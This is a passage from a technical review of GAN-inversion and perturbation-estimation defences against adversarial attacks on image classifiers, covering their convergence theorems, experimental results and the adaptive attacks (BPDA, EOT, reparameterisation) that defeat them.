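These convergence results require the local error bound to hold. Thaker and colleagues conjecture that it does in practice, partly because GAN inversion works well in many applications. To test this, they built small generators of the form G(z) = σ(Wz) and inverted images whose true codes they knew, which let them compute μ directly. The activation σ was a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope s instead of setting them to zero.

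The table shows the average μ for three kinds of non-random weights, each with 100 outputs. The last column uses weights with added Gaussian noise.

| Rows of W | Latent numbers | Average μ | Average μ with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of two perpendicular unit vectors | 2 | 0.013 | 2.17 |
| Vandermonde: (1, i) for i from 1 to 100, normalised | 2 | 0.64 | – |
| Copies of the four rows of a Hadamard matrix, which are perpendicular and contain only 1 and −1 | 4 | 1.07 | 2.61 |

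The searches converged to the right code in every case. The figures 0.013 and 2.17 are not directly comparable, because the first comes from a search for both the image and the perturbation and the second from plain inversion. With random weights and 10 latent numbers, μ grew with the number of outputs, which agrees with the theorems that require wide layers.

These values are hard to interpret without ρ and ν, which Thaker and colleagues do not report for these examples. Doubling the loss would double μ, ρ and ν without changing the search problem. For the Vandermonde weights, ρ is about 198 where all the neurons are active, so a μ of 0.64 is well under 1% of ρ. The theorem also needs one μ that holds at every step, so the relevant statistic is the smallest ratio on each path, but Thaker and colleagues averaged along the path for the random weights.

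The smoothness assumption excludes every generator in these experiments because the leaky ReLU is not differentiable at zero. It also excludes most trained image generators. DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, normally uses ReLUs, and StyleGAN uses leaky ReLUs.

A more basic limitation is that plain inversion of these small generators could not have violated the error bound. The difference between two outputs of a leaky ReLU is always between s and 1 times the difference between the inputs. The gradient for a one-layer generator is therefore

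∇f(z) = 2WᵀDW(z − z*),

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries between s² and 1. Its length is at least 2s² times the smallest eigenvalue of WᵀW, times the distance to z*. The error bound thus holds everywhere whenever the columns of W are linearly independent, as they are in all these examples. The experiments confirm something that is provable for one layer, and they provide no evidence about deeper generators.

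### How a second layer can break the condition

This argument fails with two layers because the activation patterns at z and z* can differ in the hidden layer. For example, suppose the code z is a single number and the hidden layer contains the leaky ReLUs of z and −z. The second layer can then map positive codes to one straight arm and negative codes to another, so the range is a V.

Suppose the arms of the V meet at 60° and the true image lies on the right arm, at distance 1 from the corner. A search that starts on the left arm moves to the closest point there, which is 0.5 from the corner. The gradient at that point is zero, but the code has the wrong sign and the squared error is 0.75, so the error bound fails for every μ > 0, even though the generator can reproduce the image exactly. Rounding the corner would not remove the false solution.

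Whether the condition holds therefore depends on both the generator and where the search starts. A random restart that lands on the right arm would succeed.

### Whether random-like weights imply the error bound

Thaker and colleagues also argue that their assumption is weaker than those of earlier theorems. They state in Corollary 7 that if every layer satisfies the weight distribution condition, the local error bound holds along the search path and the search converges linearly.

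The proof relies on Hand and Voroninski's result that every code outside small regions around z* and the false solution has a downhill direction. The gradient at such a code cannot be zero, so some positive μ works there. The proof then cites Huang and colleagues to show that the search stays away from the false solution, and concludes that the error bound holds along the whole path.

That conclusion does not follow, because μ can be positive at each point and still shrink towards zero as the search proceeds, leaving no single positive μ that holds for all of them. For example, f(z) = z⁴ has a downhill direction everywhere except at its minimum, but the ratio of its gradient to the distance from that minimum is 4z². Starting from z = 1 with η = 0.1, gradient descent converges only sublinearly, reaching about 0.11 after 100 steps and about 0.011 after 10,000.

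A second gap is that, as Huang and colleagues point out, Hand and Voroninski do not analyse the loss in the region around z*, which a search must enter to converge.

Huang and colleagues' proof contains the missing estimates for ReLU generators. They show that, without noise and close to z*, the gradient of ½f differs from 2^(−d)(z − z*) by at most an eighth of that vector's length, where d is the number of layers. The gradient's length is therefore at least (7/8) · 2^(−d) times the distance to z*. Further away, their lower bound on the gradient implies that the ratio of its length to that distance is at least C · 2^(−d) · d³√κ, where C is a constant and κ is the constant in the weight distribution condition. Together, these bounds give one μ for the whole path, but for two layers and κ = 1/2⁹⁰ it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ · C.

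Even with this repair, Corollary 7 has three problems:

- The results it cites are for ReLUs, while Theorem 6 requires a smooth activation.
- Thaker and colleagues' algorithm lacks the sign check that keeps Huang and colleagues' search away from the false solution.
- A positive μ is not enough for Theorem 6, which also requires μ² > 32ρν/9.

The corollary is also unnecessary for random-like weights, because Huang and colleagues already prove linear convergence once the search is near z*. It does not independently support the local error bound.

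### How often searches succeed on trained generators

Song, Fan and Lafferty (2019) provide better evidence in *Surfing*. They trained generators on Fashion-MNIST and tried to recover the codes of images those generators had produced. They ran 300 trials per setting, each with a random true code, a random starting code and a single search. The search used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number in the code. A trial succeeded if the recovered code was within 0.01 of the true one.

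Each cell gives the success rate of an ordinary search, then that of the paper's own method, surfing. WGAN is the Wasserstein GAN, and WGAN-GP is a variant with a different training penalty.

| Generator | 5 latent numbers | 10 latent numbers | 20 latent numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.3% / 99.3% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| DCGAN | 50.3% / 91.3% | 69.3% / 96.7% | 67.7% / 99.3% |
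| WGAN | 48.3% / 86.7% | 75.0% / 99.3% | 91.0% / 100% |
| WGAN-GP | 46.7% / 92.0% | 63.7% / 97.7% | 69.7% / 99.0% |

On the GANs, between 9% and 53% of ordinary searches failed, although the generators could reproduce every target exactly. Song, Fan and Lafferty observe that ordinary searches can converge to a point far from the true code. The gradient vanishes there, so the local error bound cannot hold on that path. Some failures may have other causes, such as a search that stopped too early or a different code that gives nearly the same image. Still, the bound evidently does not hold for every starting code on these GANs. It is more plausible for the variational autoencoders, where almost every search succeeded.

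Thaker and colleagues do not rely on single searches for real images either. On MNIST, they begin with ten random restarts, as in Defense-GAN.

Surfing uses copies of the generator saved during training, so it requires access to the training run. It starts with the untrained generator, whose loss surface is simple, and finds the best code for the target image. That code becomes the starting point for the next saved copy, and the process repeats up to the fully trained generator. In these experiments the copies were 40 training steps apart, so the method needs many more searches than usual.

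Song, Fan and Lafferty prove that a more elaborate version of surfing finds the best code for the trained generator. They assume that the best code is unique and moves continuously as the weights change, that the saved copies of the generator are close enough together, and that the first search succeeds. If the best code jumps during training, the method can fail. The theorem does not assume that the trained weights look random, and *Provable Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors via Langevin Dynamics* had also proved convergence under other assumptions by 2021. Thaker and colleagues' claim to have given the first analysis that doesn't assume random weights is therefore debatable.

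### How small μ is likely to be

Even when a search succeeds, μ may be too small for the theorem to be useful. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) measured how quickly the image changes as the code moves in different directions. They computed the Hessian of the squared perceptual distance between G(z) and G(z*) at z = z*. This is the Hessian of the inversion loss at its solution, with perceptual distance in place of pixel error.

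They did this at 100 to 1,000 random codes for each of several trained GANs, from DCGAN to StyleGAN2. The eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, with a few directions changing the image a lot and most hardly changing it.

Gradient descent removes the error along the steep directions first, so late in the search the remaining error lies mostly along the flattest ones. The ratio of gradient to distance then approaches the smallest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues span five orders of magnitude, μ would be at most ρ/100,000, and Theorem 6 would require ν to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ times ρ. The bound based on the loss avoids that requirement, but it would guarantee a loss of 1% of its initial value only after almost 5 × 10¹⁰ steps. Squared pixel distance may give a different spread, but the spread would have to be far smaller for either guarantee to be practical.

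In practice, a search can reach a good image faster than this, because the flattest directions barely affect the image. In a test with 185 people, only 48.5% reported seeing any change when the code moved along the ten flattest directions, compared with 93.5% for the ten steepest, even though the moves along the steepest were 5 to 10 times shorter. Stopping before the search has converged along the flat directions may even help a defence, as early stopping seemed to on MNIST.

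Training seems partly responsible for the uneven spectrum. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights of BigGAN, a large network that generates photographs of many kinds of objects, its eigenvalues became more even and the largest one shrank. In the trained network, successive layers amplify the same directions, and shuffling destroys this alignment. Theorems about random weights therefore apply to an easier problem than inverting a trained generator.

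The steep directions are similar across the latent space, which suggests a way to speed up the search. Wang and Ponce averaged the Hessian over many codes once, then rotated the latent coordinates to line up with its eigenvectors so that Adam could choose a suitable step size for each direction. This consistently gave closer matches to real photographs with BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and a third GAN, but they did not test attacked images.

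### Checking the condition on a particular generator

Thaker and colleagues leave it to future work to prove the local error bound for particular classes of generator. No later work appears to have done so, or to have measured μ on a trained image generator. A defender can estimate it as follows:

1. Draw random codes z* and generate their images G(z*).
2. Invert each image from a random starting code and record ‖∇f(z_k)‖ / ‖z_k − z*‖ at every step. The smallest value is the largest μ that holds on that path.
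3. Estimate ρ and ν from the Hessian at points on the path and on the straight lines from the path to z*. Wang and Ponce describe a method for finding the extreme eigenvalues that never builds the full matrix. It only multiplies the Hessian by vectors, and each product takes two gradient computations.
4. Check whether μ² exceeds 32ρν/9, and calculate 1 − μ²/ρ² for the guarantee based on the loss.

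A search that gets stuck far from z* gives a μ close to zero. The proportion of such searches can be used to estimate how many restarts the defence needs. The test works only on the generator's own images, because a real photograph has no known true code.

### Inputs that the generator cannot reproduce

Theorem 6 assumes that the input is exactly G(z*), which excludes almost all real photographs and most attacked ones. However, the proof only requires the gradient to vanish at z*, which is also true when G(z*) is the closest image to the input in the generator's range. The same argument then shows linear convergence to the closest image, provided the error bound holds around z*.

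The error bound may be harder to satisfy when the generator cannot reproduce the input exactly. For a reproducible image, the Hessian's second term is zero at the solution because the residual is zero. For other inputs a residual always remains, and if the generator's range curves towards the input, the second term makes the loss flatter around z*. A large enough residual can reduce the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue to zero, and then the bound does not hold near the solution for any μ > 0.

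For an attacked input, the closest image may not be the right one, so the error can still be as large as γ + 2ε. Thaker and colleagues' main algorithm is meant to reduce this error by treating the perturbation as a second unknown.

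## Estimating the image and the perturbation together

If a defender could estimate the perturbation δ, they could subtract it from the input x' and invert something closer to the clean image.

Estimating δ is one aim of reverse engineering of deceptions, in which researchers use an attacked input to work out how the attacker made it. *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (Yao, Guo et al., 2024) divides the field by whether the attacker wants to deceive a machine or a person. For attacks on classifiers, researchers try to recover the perturbation, the attack algorithm and its settings, or details of the targeted classifier. For images meant to deceive people, they try to recover the settings of the generative model or find the altered regions. Yao and colleagues describe estimating perturbations as closely related to adversarial purification.

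### Building both parts from training examples

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, try to recover the class of the clean image and the norm that limited the attack (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞). They model the input as

x' = D_s c_s + D c.

The columns of D_s are training images, and the columns of the attack dictionary D are perturbations computed on training images. The vectors c_s and c contain the weights on the columns of D_s and D. D_s has one block of columns per class, and D has one block per combination of class and attack type. With 200 training images per class, ten classes and three attack types, D has 6,000 columns.

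An input with one class and one attack type should need only one block from each dictionary. The method therefore looks for coefficients that reproduce x' and minimise the ℓ1/ℓ2 norm, which is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of their blocks. Minimising this norm tends to set whole blocks to zero without forcing individual coefficients within an active block to zero.

Image space divides into many regions within which a ReLU classifier is linear, apart from a constant. The gradient of its loss at any point in a region equals Pv, where the matrix P is the same throughout the region and v has one entry per class. Gradients at training images in that region can therefore be combined to give the gradient at a new image there, which is the argument for building new attacks from old ones.

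This argument has two gaps. Thaker and colleagues say that one training image of the right class in the region is enough, but v differs between images. With ten classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the entries of v sum to zero, so v can vary in nine dimensions and the region may have to contain nine training images.

The argument also concerns gradients, but a one-step ℓ∞ attack uses only their signs. For example, the gradients (1, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1) both have the sign pattern (1, 1, 1). Subtracting 1.5 times the first from the second gives (1.5, 0.5, −0.5), whose sign pattern is (1, 1, −1). No linear combination of the two training attacks can produce that pattern. The dictionary may still approximate such attacks well, but this has to be tested experimentally.

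### When the dictionary method provably works

Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that many pairs of image and perturbation add up to the same input. They prove that the method finds the right class and attack type for every input of a given kind if and only if the correct blocks can always reproduce the input with a smaller ℓ1/ℓ2 norm than the wrong blocks can.

They also give a sufficient condition that depends only on the dictionaries. For a vector v of length one and a block with m columns, let the similarity be the root mean square of the m inner products between v and the columns, which all have length one. The condition compares two numbers over all v in the space spanned by the correct image and attack blocks:

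- the lowest value that the similarity to the better-matching correct block ever takes
- the highest value that the similarity to any wrong block ever takes.

Recovery is guaranteed if the lowest correct similarity is above the highest wrong one.

This condition is very hard to satisfy with 200 columns per block. If the 400 columns of the two correct blocks are linearly independent, some direction v has squared inner products with them that add up to at most 1. Its similarity to each correct block is then at most √(1/200) = 0.07. Every wrong block would need a similarity below 0.07 to every image of the correct class, so digits of different classes would have to barely overlap. MNIST digits are centred and overlap much more. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the MNIST experiments, although the method may still work there because the condition is not necessary.

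The linear image model is better suited to data that lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, such as photographs of one face under varying light. On a dataset of 38 faces photographed this way, the method averaged 96.3% accuracy under three PGD attacks, compared with 24.3% for the undefended classifier and 70.3% for a version of the method without the attack dictionary.

On MNIST, the attack dictionary raised average accuracy from 68.3% to 82.8% under PGD, the algorithm used to generate the dictionary's columns. Under three other attack algorithms, average accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 82.9%, and for two of them the version without the dictionary did slightly better.

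### Replacing the image model with a generator

In their 2023 method, Thaker and colleagues keep the attack dictionary but replace D_s c_s with the output of a GAN. The model becomes x' ≈ G(z) + Dc, and the method minimises

‖x' − G(z) − Dc‖² + λ Σ_b ‖c_b‖,

where c_b is the part of c that belongs to block b and λ sets the strength of the block-sparsity penalty. The algorithm alternates between the two unknowns:

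1. Run Defense-GAN on x' to get a starting code z. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this takes ten restarts of 100 steps.
2. Take a gradient step on z, which moves G(z) towards x' − Dc.
3. Take a gradient step on c, which moves Dc towards x' − G(z).
4. Shorten each block of c by ηλ, where η is the step size, and set any block shorter than that to zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run 500 times, then give G(z) to the classifier.

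For each block, the method subtracts G(z) and that block's contribution Dc from x'. It then identifies the attack type by picking the block that leaves the smallest remainder.

On CIFAR-10, the method searches the extended space W+ of a StyleGAN-XL generator. Thaker and colleagues describe sampling 10,000 starting codes and running 3,000 steps from each. Taken literally, this means 30 million gradient steps per image before the alternation begins, compared with 1,000 on MNIST.

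Thaker and colleagues set the penalty weight λ for each input by calculating the value at which the best c would be exactly zero and multiplying it by 0.35. If the mismatch x' − G(z) has length a and lies along a single dictionary column, the best coefficient is a − λ/2, which reaches zero at λ = 2a. Their rule then gives λ = 0.7a and a coefficient of 0.65a, so the method attributes 65% of the mismatch to an attack.

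The same calculation applies to a clean image, where the mismatch comes from the representation gap. Because λ is always below the value that would make c zero, the method finds an "attack" in almost any image that the generator cannot reproduce exactly. It also has no output for "no attack", so a defender would need a separate detector to identify clean images.

### Joint estimation as inversion with a different distance

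It helps to eliminate c from the problem. For a given mismatch r = x' − G(z), define

R(r) = min over c of ‖r − Dc‖² + λ Σ_b ‖c_b‖.

The joint method then looks for the code that minimises R(x' − G(z)), whereas Defense-GAN minimises ‖x' − G(z)‖². R is never larger than the squared distance, and it is smaller for mismatches that resemble known attacks. In the single-column example, R is 0.58a² instead of a². This improves the fit of the true image relative to images whose mismatch with x' does not resemble an attack.

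All of this benefit comes from the dictionary and its blocks. If the method instead allowed any δ and penalised its squared length with weight λ, the best δ for a mismatch r would be r/(1 + λ), leaving a loss of λ/(1 + λ) · ‖r‖². This is a constant times the Defense-GAN loss, so the best code would be the same as Defense-GAN's.

### What Theorems 3 and 5 prove

Theorem 3 concerns the algorithm without the penalty (λ = 0). It assumes that some pair reproduces the input exactly, x' = G(z*) + Dc*. It also assumes a smooth activation function and a joint version of the local error bound, in which f is the squared error:

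‖∇_z f‖² + ‖∇_c f‖² ≥ μ²(‖z_k − z*‖² + ‖c_k − c*‖²).

Under the same step-size and curvature conditions as Theorem 6, the combined squared error ‖z_k − z*‖² + ‖c_k − c*‖² shrinks at every step by at least the same factor. Theorem 6, the result for plain inversion, is the special case where c is always zero.

Theorem 5 covers the algorithm with the penalty. Its main assumption is that the progress available in one step is at least proportional to how far the total loss F is above its minimum F*. With a step size of 1/ρ, this gives

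F_{k+1} − F* ≤ (1 − μ/(2ρ)) · (F_k − F*),

where μ is now the constant in that assumption. The theorem says nothing about how fast z and c converge, or whether they converge to the right values.

### Why convergence does not separate image from attack

On MNIST, D has 6,000 columns of only 784 pixels each. If D has full row rank, its columns can combine to give any image-sized vector, so every code z has a c with Dc = x' − G(z). Without the penalty, every image the generator can produce would then fit the input perfectly, and the squared error couldn't be used to tell which is right. The same could happen on CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 colour values.

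Theorem 3 still holds in this situation, but it is much less useful because it doesn't guarantee that the search approaches the pair the attacker started from. Any of the infinitely many exact pairs could serve as (z*, c*), and the error bound can hold along a whole path only for the pair that the search approaches.

Suppose the generator is the linear G(z) = Wz from earlier, whose columns are orthonormal, and D is the identity matrix, which has full row rank. If the search starts from the Defense-GAN solution with c = 0, the mismatch is perpendicular to the generator's range, so the gradient with respect to z is zero. Only c changes, until it equals the initial mismatch. The loss falls to zero at a linear rate, but the image is still the one Defense-GAN found.

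The penalty therefore has to separate the image from the attack, but Theorem 5 does not show that it does. Thaker and colleagues note that the minimiser of the penalised loss is not necessarily the true image and perturbation. Several different images may also have nearly the same loss.

The penalty does not help against perturbations that keep the image within the generator's range, which also defeat plain inversion. If the attacked input is itself an image G(z'), the pair z = z', c = 0 has a total loss of zero. Producing the input from the true image requires a non-zero perturbation, so the true image has a positive loss. Theorem 5 would then guarantee convergence to the loss of the attacked image.

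The 2022 method has a condition under which it identifies the correct classes, though the condition is too strict for MNIST. The 2023 method has no such condition. Establishing one would require proving that R(x' − G(z)) is lower for the correct image than for any image of another class, and that proof would need assumptions about how the generator's range relates to the attack dictionary.

*NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a defence based on a diffusion model, has the same problem. It estimates the clean image and the parameters of the perturbation by alternating updates. Its objective combines the image's likelihood under the diffusion model, a penalty on the perturbation and the error in reproducing the input. Nan, Li and colleagues show that if the perturbation is additive and has no penalty, it can account for any difference between the estimated image and the input. Only the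 image likelihood then remains in the objective, and the input affects the result only as the starting point.

Nan and colleagues found that a penalty helped. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, maximising the likelihood alone gave 70.1% accuracy under attack, and the full method gave 82.8%. For additive perturbations they penalise the squared length of δ, so eliminating δ leaves a penalty on the squared distance between the image and the input. The improvement may therefore come from keeping the image close to the input rather than from separating the image from the attack.

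Accuracy also depends heavily on the penalty weight. In a test on traffic signs distorted by shifting pixels, with the weight on the reproduction error set to 5, accuracy was 44% with no penalty, 57% with a penalty weight of 0.01 and 6% with a penalty weight of 1. Nan and colleagues chose the weights using attacked validation images, which a defender facing an unknown attack may not have.

### Accuracy under attack

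Thaker and colleagues compare their method on MNIST with classifiers adversarially trained on either one attack type or all of them. The attack budgets are those given earlier for MNIST.

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.0% | 0.03% | 44.1% | 42.0% | 28.7% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 90.3% | 68.8% | 61.8% | 73.6% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
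| Adversarial training on ℓ1 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 38.7% | 74.6% | 37.8% |
| Adversarial training on all three | 98.3% | 62.7% | 70.2% | 70.4% | 67.8% |
| Dictionaries for image and attack (2022) | 92% | 77.3% | 85.3% | 86.0% | 82.8% |
| GAN and attack dictionary (2023) | 94% | 75.3% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 84.2% |

The GAN method has the highest average, but adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks beats it by 15 points under those attacks, and all the adversarially trained classifiers are more accurate on clean images. The GAN improves on the 2022 method by only 1.4 points on average. (The 2022 paper gives that method a clean accuracy of 94%, not 92%.)

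The comparison also favours the two dictionary-based methods, because the attacks target only the undefended classifier and ignore the search and the dictionary. Adversarial training adds no step before the classifier, so an attack on the trained classifier's weights targets the whole defence.

The GAN matters much more on the other datasets. The table gives averages over the three attack types. A random guess at the attack type would be right 33.3% of the time.

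| Dataset | Image class, no defence | Image class, 2022 method | Image class, GAN method | Attack type, 2022 method | Attack type, GAN method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.7% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 51.9% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8% | 23.7% | 66.3% | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 17% | 78% | 37.7% | 56% |

These results support replacing the linear image model with a generator. They do not show that estimating the perturbation improves classification, because Thaker and colleagues report no results for Defense-GAN alone. Their method starts from the Defense-GAN reconstruction, which they say already resembles a clean image. The 500 alternating steps that follow may have raised the accuracy, lowered it or left it unchanged. A fair test would run the same 500 steps with c fixed at zero.

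The CIFAR-10 results come from only 100 test images, so an accuracy of 78% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The attack budgets also differ greatly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.03 × √3,072 = 1.7, while the ℓ2 budget is 0.05. An image attacked within that ℓ2 budget is almost identical to the clean one. The GAN method labelled 87% of these images correctly, compared with 96% for the undefended classifier on clean images, so most of the gap probably comes from imperfect reconstruction.

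### Identifying the attack type

On MNIST, the GAN method correctly identified the attack type for 92.3% of ℓ∞ attacks, 95.8% of ℓ1 attacks and 63% of ℓ2 attacks. Thaker and colleagues note that ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks are hard to tell apart. The much lower accuracy on ℓ2 than on ℓ1 suggests that the method often misclassifies ℓ2 attacks as ℓ1.

The perturbation does not always determine the attack type. A one-step ℓ2 attack follows the gradient, a one-step ℓ1 attack changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, and a one-step ℓ∞ attack changes every pixel by the same amount. If only one pixel has a non-zero gradient, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks point in the same direction. If all the gradients have the same magnitude, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks point in the same direction. Real gradients fall between these extremes. The size of the perturbation cannot distinguish the attacks either, because the dictionary's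 columns have length one.

Accuracy was lower on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was 77% for ℓ2 attacks but only 48% for ℓ∞ and 44% for ℓ1. Thaker and colleagues suspect that the classifier, a WideResNet, is the cause, because their justification for the attack dictionary applies only to fully connected, locally linear networks.

In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) prove a more general limit, that different attackers can produce the same attack on a linear model. The paper describes an attacker by what they know about the classifier, the changes they can make and their goal. Whichever two of these are fixed, some choice of the third makes the observed attack optimal. This holds even when the defender knows the perturbation exactly, whereas with inversion the defender has to estimate it first.

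An inferred attacker can be useful even if it differs from the real one. When Choi and colleagues trained simple models against attackers inferred from observed attacks, they usually obtained 90% to 100% of the robustness gained by training against the true attacker. Similarly, misidentifying the attack type may not harm an inversion-based defence if the estimated image still has the right class.

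### Training a denoiser to estimate the perturbation

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, estimate the perturbation with a denoising network instead of a search or a dictionary. They train the network on pairs of attacked and clean ImageNet photographs. Its output estimates the clean image, and the input minus the output estimates δ.

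The training loss includes the pixel error and two terms based on a classifier's predictions. The first encourages the denoised image to receive the same label as the clean image. The second encourages the clean image plus the estimated perturbation to receive the same label as the attacked image, which tests whether the estimate captures the part of δ that fools the classifier.

A denoiser trained only on pixel error had a smaller average ℓ2 error than the full method (9.3 compared with 13.0), but its output received the same label as the clean image only 42.8% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the full method. As with GAN inversion on CIFAR-10, a closer reconstruction did not improve classification. The full method's estimated perturbation reproduced the attacked image's label in 80.4% of cases.

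Gong and colleagues also tested attacks that were not used in training. Under AutoAttack, the denoised image kept the clean image's label 94.6% of the time. This rate fell to 36.3% when they used PGD to attack the denoiser and classifier together, with an ℓ∞ budget of 20/255. Thaker and colleagues report no such test of their GAN method.

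## How attackers who know the defence defeat it

Gong and colleagues' denoiser failed most often when the attack targeted the denoiser and classifier together. Defense-GAN also fails against such attackers. First, its search makes gradients hard to compute, but the harmful perturbations still exist and an attacker can find them by other means. Second, the generator can produce images that are close to a clean image but that the classifier mislabels, and even a perfect search would pass these to the classifier unchanged.

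### Hidden gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who wrote *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design deprives the attacker of useful gradients. They distinguish three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step that has no derivative, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable.
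- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence uses random numbers.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, which multiply the gradient by so many matrices that it shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

Defense-GAN starts from random codes and takes 200 steps, so the second and third causes both apply. As shown earlier, each step multiplies the derivative of the code by I − ηH. If the Hessian H has an eigenvalue of −0.5 and the step size η is 0.1, each step multiplies the derivative by 1.05 in the corresponding direction. Over 200 such steps, the derivative would grow by a factor of about 17,000 in that direction.

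Athalye and his co-authors also list signs that a defence is hiding gradients rather than removing adversarial examples. One is that black-box attacks beat white-box ones, as they did against some Defense-GAN classifiers. Another is that an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails. Such an attack could replace the image with a digit from another class, so accuracy should fall to almost zero. The Carlini-Wagner attack in Samangouei and colleagues' experiments had no such limit, yet Defense-GAN kept at least 92% accuracy on MNIST.

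A third sign is that multi-step attacks do no better than single-step ones. The 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack did no more damage than single-step FGSM against three of the four MNIST classifiers.

### Three ways around the problem

The defended classifier is C(P(x)), where P purifies the input and C classifies the result. Athalye and colleagues describe three techniques for attacking it when P has no useful gradient.

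**Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** runs the real purifier P forwards but replaces it with a simpler function when computing gradients. P should return something close to its input, so the simplest replacement is the identity function. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image P(x) and applies it to x. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

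BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The attack had to run the real purifier on the forward pass, because using the differentiable approximation on both passes was completely ineffective. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

**Expectation over transformation (EOT)** lets an attacker handle randomness in the defence. If the defence applies a random transformation t, the attacker maximises the average loss over many draws of t. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by running the defence several times and averaging the gradients.

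**Reparameterisation** avoids differentiating P. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs P leaves unchanged, so that P(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The defended classifier's output for h(z) is then C(h(z)), which the attacker can differentiate with respect to z. If P is a perfect projection onto a generator's range, the generator can serve as h. The encoder-based attack in *Invert and Defend* is an approximate version of this technique.

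### Adversarial examples within the range

Athalye and colleagues first used reparameterisation to attack an idealised Defense-GAN that always finds the closest image in the range. They trained a Wasserstein GAN with Samangouei and colleagues' code and a classifier that labelled 99.3% of MNIST digits correctly. For each clean image x, they inverted x to get a starting code and then minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

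where ℓ pushes the classifier towards a wrong label and c sets the balance. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. Each attack took 50,000 steps, which ran in under a minute.

The attack succeeded on every image, at an average ℓ2 distance of about 2.1 from the clean image, compared with 1.45 for attacks on the undefended classifier. It produces adversarial examples that lie in the generator's range, so even a perfect projection returns them unchanged and has a robust accuracy of 0%. That figure assumes no limit on distance, and some of the examples may be farther than 2.1 from the clean image.

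The increase from 1.45 to 2.1 may overstate the benefit of a perfect projection. The attack considered only inputs that lie exactly in the range, so each perturbation also had to cover the representation gap between the clean image and the range. An attacker can avoid that cost. If G(z*) is the reconstruction of x and G(z') is a mislabelled image nearby, the attacker can submit

x' = x + G(z') − G(z*).

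This input is as far from the range as x was. If the range is flat, a perfect projection maps the input exactly to G(z'), and the perturbation only needs to be as large as the distance between two images in the range. On a curved range, this result is only approximate.

An attacker may do better still by submitting an image between the clean image and the mislabelled one. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves how much this can help. Suppose x lies in the range and the nearest range image with a different label is at distance r.

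1. To change the label, the attacker needs an input x' whose projection is at least r away from x.
2. The projection is the closest range image to x', so it is no further from x' than x is.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to the projection is at most twice the distance from x to x'.

The perturbation must therefore have length at least r/2. This is the earlier bound γ + 2ε + τ with γ and τ equal to zero. If r is at most 2.1, as it was on average in the MNIST attack, the theorem guarantees protection only against perturbations shorter than about 1.05. That is less than the 1.45 needed to fool the undefended classifier, so the theorem does not establish that projection helped.

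### Whether such examples are unavoidable

Fawzi and colleagues also prove that if a generator is smooth, every classifier changes its label between nearby images in the range. Let L be the most the image can move when the code moves by one unit. If the codes are standard Gaussian and no class covers more than half of the generated images, the share of generated images within η of another one with a different label is at least

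1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

When η = 2L, 83% of images are within a distance η of an image with a different label. A latent code of 100 numbers typically has length 10. If typical images also have length 10 and L = 1, that distance is a fifth of a typical image's length.

The theorem does not imply that these labels are wrong, because the label has to change somewhere along a smooth path from a 3 to an 8, and a person would change their answer too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, smooth generators with many latent dimensions cannot describe natural images accurately.

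Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, count only wrong labels. They use a separate generator for each class and ask how far a classifier's existing errors spread. If a classifier mislabels a share α of each class, the share of images with a mislabelled range image within the budget ε is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L),

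where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. (The full result subtracts a small term because L need hold only for most codes.) With α = 1%, at least 9% of images are vulnerable when ε equals L, and at least 37% when ε is twice L.

Zhang and colleagues estimated this limit with conditional generators trained on MNIST and ImageNet, and found that the best adversarially trained classifiers fell well short of it. Most on-range adversarial examples therefore seem to be a result of flaws in the classifier rather than an unavoidable consequence of a smooth range.

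### The attack that left 55%

The images from the generator's range that defeated a perfect projection did not defeat the real Defense-GAN. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to its search, which does not find the closest image exactly. When they submitted an image from the range, the search returned a different one, which the classifier often labelled correctly.

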